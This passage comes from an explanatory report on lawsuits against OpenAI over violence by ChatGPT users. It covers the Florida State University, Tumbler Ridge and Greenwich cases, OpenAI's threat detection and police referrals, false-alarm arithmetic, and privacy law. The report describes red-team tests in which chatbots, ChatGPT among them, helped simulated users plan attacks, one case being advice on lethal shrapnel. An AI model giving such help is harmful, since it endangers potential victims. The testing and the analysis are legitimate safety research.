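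A few days later the province itself sued OpenAI for not telling the authorities about the shooter's chats, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. It filed the suit in California, according to Mall (2026), in *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*. This weakens OpenAI's argument, because the government whose interests the company cited has chosen an American court. The argument about witnesses and records is stronger, because most of those outside OpenAI are in British Columbia, and a court there can more easily compel people to give evidence. But OpenAI has the records of its decision not to call the police.

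The choice of country could greatly affect the damages. Canadian courts limit compensation for pain and suffering to somewhat less than C$500,000, and British Columbia does not compensate families for grief. A couple whose 12-year-old died could recover very little there. No ruling on OpenAI's motions had been reported as of early December 2026. If OpenAI wins, the court may never decide whether the company should have called the police, and the Florida plaintiffs would lose a potentially useful precedent.

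### How the Florida case differs

| | Greenwich | Tumbler Ridge | Florida State University |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user told ChatGPT | That people, including his mother, were conspiring against him. The public chats do not mention killing her. | Conversations that OpenAI's software flagged as "gun violence activity and planning". The text is mostly unpublished. | Suicidal remarks and questions about school shootings, guns and the student union. No published message states a plan. |
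| What OpenAI knew before the killing | No public evidence that staff read the chats | The software flagged the account, and OpenAI banned it and decided not to call the police. | No public evidence that staff read the chats |
| Who has sued, and where | The mother's estate in state court and the son's in federal court, both in San Francisco | 37 victims and relatives in federal court in San Francisco, and the province, also in California | A widow and three wounded students in federal court in Tallahassee. The Morales family has announced a suit. |

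The public evidence differs in each case. In Florida, the criminal case made Ikner's messages public. Soelberg and Van Rootselaar are dead, so no murder trial will make their messages public. The Greenwich plaintiffs have the conversations that Soelberg chose to film. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the public knows that the messages alarmed OpenAI but not exactly what they contained.

The Florida plaintiffs have the advantage of being able to show a judge the exact answers they object to, including one from three minutes before the attack. But the records also help OpenAI's defense, above all because they contain no stated plan.

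It would be easier for the California plaintiffs to question OpenAI's employees in person, because most of the company's senior staff work in San Francisco.

### Whether anyone at OpenAI saw Ikner's messages

No public evidence shows that OpenAI staff saw Ikner's messages before the shooting. The company has said that it identified his account after learning of the attack, and the students who sued in July do not know whether anyone had read his messages earlier.

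OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account after her conversations alarmed the company. Ikner was still using ChatGPT at 11:54 on the morning of the shooting, and there is no report that OpenAI ever suspended his account. This difference is weak, indirect evidence that no one at OpenAI had read his messages and found them alarming, though someone may have read them and found them harmless.

Another user may have passed a human review in this way. Edelson PC describes a suit by a woman who says that her former partner used ChatGPT to harass her. She alleges that OpenAI's safety system flagged him for "mass casualty weapons" and that a human reviewer then restored his account. (That may also explain the strange passages in the complaint by Tiru Chabba's widow about fixation on identifiable people and restored access. They would fit the harassment suit much better, and her lawyers may have borrowed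 them.)

The Tumbler Ridge case also helps to show what OpenAI could have done in April 2025. The company's system for reviewing threats flagged Van Rootselaar in June, two months after the FSU shooting. That weakens a possible defence that the system did not exist when Ikner was writing because OpenAI did not publish a description of it until August. OpenAI also had an investigations team before the shooting. Tim Marple, whom Bond interviewed, worked on it in 2024, although the team may have been looking for other kinds of misuse then.

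Even with a working review system, OpenAI would have had less time to act in Florida. It had eight months between flagging Van Rootselaar and the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Ikner showed an interest in school shootings in March 2025, but he sent his most alarming messages in the three hours before the attack. If staff had taken a day to review his account after it was flagged, they would have read those messages too late.

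OpenAI's knowledge of the danger affects what the plaintiffs must prove. A supermarket knows that floors get slippery in winter, but a customer who falls on a puddle nobody had noticed must still show that a careful store would have found it. If an employee had seen the puddle and walked past, the customer's case is much easier. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that OpenAI saw the danger and did too little about it, while the Florida plaintiffs can so far argue only that OpenAI should have looked for it.

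OpenAI could still win the Tumbler Ridge suits, because knowing about a danger does not always create a legal duty to report it. But because of what it knew, OpenAI cannot use the defense central to its Florida motion, that it could not have known the user was dangerous. That knowledge also makes the aiding-and-abetting claim less far-fetched, although there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted to help Van Rootselaar.

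If OpenAI were liable only when an employee had read the messages, AI companies would have a reason to read fewer of them. The Florida plaintiffs can use this against OpenAI's argument that it did not know. OpenAI can answer that the alternative would make companies read far more private conversations, most of them harmless. Both concerns are reasonable, but rewarding a company for not looking seems worse, since software can do most of the searching and send only the most worrying conversations to a person.

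### How many suits OpenAI faces

In the most recent overall count, published in Futurism on September 4, 2026, Dupré found that OpenAI was fighting more than 50 suits alleging that use of ChatGPT had caused psychological harm, physical injury or death to users or people around them. The 37 suits over Tumbler Ridge make up most of these, so the total reflects the number of people harmed in one attack more than the number of separate incidents.

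Other counts are compatible with hers. In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told a California judge that there were about two dozen suits and that the number could reach 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Bond counted more than 30 before the September filings, but she included suits against other AI companies.

The total has risen since September. On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old boy. Later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

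Larger figures may include other kinds of cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) described eight suits that state attorneys general announced on October 14 and five by private plaintiffs. The states' suits resemble Florida's consumer-protection case more than an injury claim, and one of the private suits is a proposed class action over the collection of children's data. Without the states' suits and the class action, the number of harm suits is probably in the high fifties or low sixties, not counting any Morales complaint.

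## How OpenAI detects threats and when it tells the police

The plaintiffs in the FSU suits allege that OpenAI either had a system that should have caught Phoenix Ikner or should have built one. OpenAI has described its system in some detail, but almost entirely since the shooting. The most complete description is *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which the company posted on April 28, 2026, a week after Florida announced its criminal investigation and a day before the first Tumbler Ridge families sued in California.

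### From refusal to police referral

OpenAI's first safeguard is training ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could help someone commit violence. The company also wants ChatGPT to answer neutral questions about violence, such as those from a history student, but leave out operational detail.

A refusal only affects the conversation in which it happens. To find dangerous users, OpenAI scans accounts with classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories such as "threat" and "harmless", and with reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before they answer. It also uses blocklists and hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known ones. Hash matching works well for finding copies of an illegal image, but it can't detect a threat in a newly typed question about a student union.

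When the software flags an account or conversation, trained staff read it alongside the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behavior. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or, in a small share of cases, pass the case on for a deeper investigation. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

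Reviewers normally see only what the software has flagged. If it never flagged Ikner, the reviewers' skill and the wording of the referral rules made no difference.

### What was in place in April 2025

Before the shooting, OpenAI had said little about how it detected threats or when it told the police. It had been publishing reports on misuse since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks, according to Gizmodo. The networks included an organized crime group, apparently based in Cambodia, and a Russian influence operation. The reports show that OpenAI could investigate accounts, but scam groups behave very differently from a lone student.

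OpenAI first disclosed on August 26, 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), that it reviews violent users and may report them to the police. It also admitted the trouble with long conversations that the wounded students cite, and that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through content they should have blocked. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Under that policy, Ikner's suicidal remarks could have given a reviewer useful context but would not have justified a call to the police on their own.

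In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company handled the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account (O'Leary, 2026). After the software flagged the account in June 2025, reviewers considered whether to ban it and whether to refer it to the police. This is the evidence closest in time to April 2025. The same steps probably existed in April, but the software's thresholds may have been different, and OpenAI has not published them for either month.

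### How the referral rules changed

In June 2025, OpenAI did not refer the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account to the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". O'Leary told Solomon that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to attack without having discussed the target, the means and the timing with ChatGPT. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria.

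She dated the change only to "several months ago", and OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for the exact date. The change must have come after the June decision, and therefore after the FSU shooting. Federal rules generally bar plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove that a company was negligent or its product defective. The plaintiffs could still use the new criteria to show that better criteria were feasible, if OpenAI disputes that.

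Ikner would have been a difficult case under the old criteria even if someone had read his messages in time. Taken together, his questions on the morning of the shooting suggest a target, means and time, but he apparently never stated a plan. The new criteria fit a user like him much better.

O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, referrals to local helplines, better detection of banned users who open new accounts, and periodic reviews of the software's thresholds for violence. The threshold reviews matter most for the FSU case if the software failed to flag Ikner.

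OpenAI still bans many users without calling the police. In July 2026, the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT had given some users detailed answers about biological weapons or poisons, and that OpenAI had suspended their accounts without notifying investigators (Lee, 2026). Some of these users may just have been curious.

### Why most alarms are false

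Attackers are so rare that even an excellent detector would mostly flag innocent people. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 900 million users, of whom 90 are planning an attack. A detector that catches 99% of the 90 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 89 people who are planning an attack and about 900,000 who aren't.

Reporting all of them to the police would be absurd. Reading all their conversations, at ten minutes each, would take 150,000 hours, or a year's work for 75 people. The company could instead add a second filter, perhaps a slower and more capable model that reads more of each conversation. Suppose this filter keeps 90% of the planners and 1% of the others. Reviewing the remaining cases would then take about 1,500 hours, or a week's work for 38 people. Suppose the reviewers also refer 90% of the planners they see and 1% of the rest.

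| Stage | Planners left | Innocent people left | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 90 | About 900 million | 1 in 10 million |
| After the detector | 89 | About 900,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| After the second filter | 80 | About 9,000 | About 1 in 113 |
| After human review | 72 | About 90 | About 4 in 9 |

The police would receive about 160 names, a manageable number, and nearly half of them would be actual planners. But the company would now have missed 18 planners, compared with one after the first detector. Relaxing the filters would catch more of them, but it would also produce more false alarms and a longer queue.

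The example also generously assumes that the second filter lets through only 1% of the innocent people it checks. A novelist writing about a school shooter would trigger both filters for the same reason. If the second filter let through 10%, reviewers would have to check 90,000 innocent people and would wrongly report about 900 of them to the police.

OpenAI's posts describe the steps but do not give their error rates. The company may also have too few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. If there was any queue, reviewers would have read Ikner's last messages too late unless the software had put him near the front.

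### Patterns across messages

Most of Ikner's questions look harmless on their own, so software that scores each message separately would have had particular trouble identifying him as a threat. If it flags only messages above a set score, a user can send dozens just below that score without being flagged.

A system that considers a user's whole history can combine weak signs. In the invented example, one user in 10 million is planning an attack. Suppose planners are 20 times as likely as other people to ask each of five questions. A user who asks one of them has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of being a planner, which is still negligible. If the questions were independent, a user who asked all five would have about a one in four chance, because each question would multiply the odds by 20, or by 3.2 million in total. The questions are not independent, since a student writing an essay on school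 shootings might ask several of them for one innocent reason, so the real chance would be much lower, though still far higher than after one question.

To judge a history this way, a company has to keep old messages, or notes on them, and decide which still matter. Running a capable model over all of Ikner's thousands of messages every time he wrote another would have been expensive.

OpenAI announced a cheaper method on May 14, 2026, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. A specially trained model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations to refuse a request or calm the user down. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

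The summaries are much narrower than the permanent record of moods and subjects that Tiru Chabba's widow says ChatGPT should have had, and they intrude less on users' privacy. They might have linked Ikner's questions on the last morning even if he had spread them over several conversations. They would probably no longer have included his questions about Timothy McVeigh, most of which were from 2024. OpenAI described the summaries as a way to guide ChatGPT's replies, not to alert a reviewer, so they would be more relevant to the plaintiffs' complaint about ChatGPT's answers than to their complaint that nobody called the police.

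In OpenAI's internal tests of conversations about harming others, safe responses improved by 16% within long conversations and by 52% across separate ones. These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not give the starting rates. If 52% is a relative increase, ChatGPT could have gone from responding safely 20% of the time to about 30%, or from 60% to 91%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying because a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat an innocent user as dangerous in later chats.

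*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a test that would make such claims easier to check. The researchers wrote 25-turn conversations in which a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and mentions signs of distress in passing. The signs either all appear at turn 21 or appear one at a time, at turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The researchers compared the replies at turn 21. Every model received the same user messages, so users' wording could not explain differences between models. The same test with signs of violence instead of distress would show how well a chatbot can "connect the dots", as the FSU plaintiffs put it.

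### Tests with users who seem to plan violence

Other researchers have tested how chatbots respond to users planning violence, though the users they invented made their intentions much clearer than Ikner did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN ran the largest of these tests in November and December 2025. They opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and the bombing of synagogues, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Eight of the ten chatbots regularly helped, and about three quarters of all responses contained help that an attacker could use.

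Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks* reports that ChatGPT helped in 61% of cases, including by explaining which shrapnel would be most lethal in an attack on a synagogue. That was below the average but still very bad for a company that says it trains its models to refuse such requests. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* puts the rate at 100% for Perplexity and 97% for Meta AI. Anthropic's Claude did best, discouraging the user in 76% of cases.

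Gizmodo noted that the test seemed limited in scope and statistical rigor. Eighteen scenarios are too few to establish small differences between chatbots, but enough to show that ChatGPT often helped. Claude's result also suggests that a chatbot could do much better with the technology of late 2025, which helps plaintiffs who want to show that a safer design was possible. The test is weaker evidence about April 2025, when OpenAI had older models. It also covers only the first safeguard, the chatbot's refusal to answer. Software can still flag an account for review when the chatbot answers a dangerous question.

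A reporter for Mother Jones ran a smaller test on April 14, 2026, with a new free ChatGPT account. ChatGPT resisted at first, but when the reporter pushed, it gave extensive advice on weapons and tactics for a mass shooting. It continued after the reporter mentioned copying the Uvalde school shooter's choice of weapon and asked about livestreaming. ChatGPT stopped cooperating about 20 minutes into the conversation. This was only one conversation, but all the warning signs were in it, so a lack of memory between chats cannot explain the failure.

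Conversations with real users are a better guide to how often chatbots encourage violence in ordinary use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined such conversations, including 82 messages in which people discussed violent thoughts about others. The chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of these cases, or about 14 messages if the percentage covers all 82. That is much lower than the rates in the CCDH test, probably because the testers kept asking for practical help while many real users were only expressing a thought. The study concerned people in delusional conversations, so its cases resemble the killing in Greenwich more than the FSU shooting.

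### More than 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI published its first figure for police referrals. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company had made more than 200 between July and September. OpenAI did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

Without that information, outsiders can't tell much from the figure about how well the system works. In the invented example, the police received about 160 names, 90 of them wrong, but the total would have been the same if only ten had been wrong. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. To check this, outsiders would need to know how many accounts the software flagged, how many of those accounts human reviewers read, and what the police found.

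In one of the two cases OpenAI cited, a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

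If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. But the lawyer's complaint is serious, because a violent message can mean something different if the chatbot had suggested a story or a game. Police who receive a referral should be able to read both sides of the conversation.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. According to Rijo, OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. The first report may appear before the Morales family's April deadline to sue, but it will not cover the period of the shooting.

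On the same day, the company announced new limits on ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). It will avoid comparing in detail how much harm the attacks did, and will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence. OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons even when a question appears harmless, according to *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters story.

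Ikner was 20, so the rule for teenagers would not have applied to him. But OpenAI also said that when a user's recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT would be more careful with information that someone could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That rule might have covered his question about the shotgun's safety, and the limits on comparing attacks might have covered his question about how many victims attract the media.

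### The privacy objection

Many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it scans conversations and may call the police, Al-Sibai reported in Futurism. People tell ChatGPT things they would not tell a friend. Some will stop if they expect a stranger to read their conversations, including people with violent thoughts who might have accepted advice to get help.

The German technology site heise online asked OpenAI whether it scans every chat, including those of paying customers, and was still waiting for an answer when it published *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. The site also wondered which country's police OpenAI would call, since the company may not know where a user is.

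OpenAI made the privacy argument itself when The New York Times demanded millions of chats as evidence in its suit against the company, saying "Your private conversations are yours". But OpenAI has also told the public that its software and staff already look at such conversations, which would make it awkward to argue in Florida that it could not be expected to do so.

The FSU plaintiffs answer the privacy objection by arguing that if OpenAI already scans for violence, they are asking it to do so competently, not to start spying on people.

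The answer works well for scanning but less well for human review and police referral, because a system that catches more people like Ikner will probably also show more innocent people's conversations to strangers and send more police to their doors. A better detector could miss fewer dangerous people and flag fewer innocent ones, but at any given level of accuracy, OpenAI can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. The privacy objection is weak against refusals, which don't require anyone to read the conversation.

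After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that Canada should seek more openness from AI companies instead of more reports to the police. Openness would help with false alarms, because the public cannot judge a threshold without knowing how many people it flags. But publishing the threshold would not have led anyone to intervene in Tumbler Ridge in 2025. A company could also do both, by reporting more threats and publishing how many of its reports were wrong.

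### Laws on reporting threats

In February 2026, Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would regulate AI if OpenAI did not change its practices, according to Geist, and The Logic reported that Ottawa had reconvened an expert panel on online harms. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reported that Sam Altman agreed to further changes in a March video call with Solomon. Voluntary promises are quicker than legislation, but OpenAI can withdraw them. The Florida attorney general's September proposal would punish companies whose chatbots engage in crimes, which is different from requiring companies to report users.

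Some older laws come closer to such a duty. US federal law allows communications providers to give the authorities a user's messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not require it. Federal law does require online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, though not to look for it. A similar law for violent threats would not help with a conversation that nobody had noticed. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the police when they learn of a likely crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but a chatbot may not count as a hosting service.

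Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", such as a developer losing control of a model or a catastrophe that kills more than 50 people. One user planning a shooting would not normally qualify.

A law requiring companies to report threats would also need a threshold. If companies had to report only specific threats against identifiable people, as psychiatrists do in Florida, the law would probably not have covered Ikner. If they had to report every suspicion, the police in the invented example could receive all 9,000 false alarms that the company's reviewers would otherwise have sorted.
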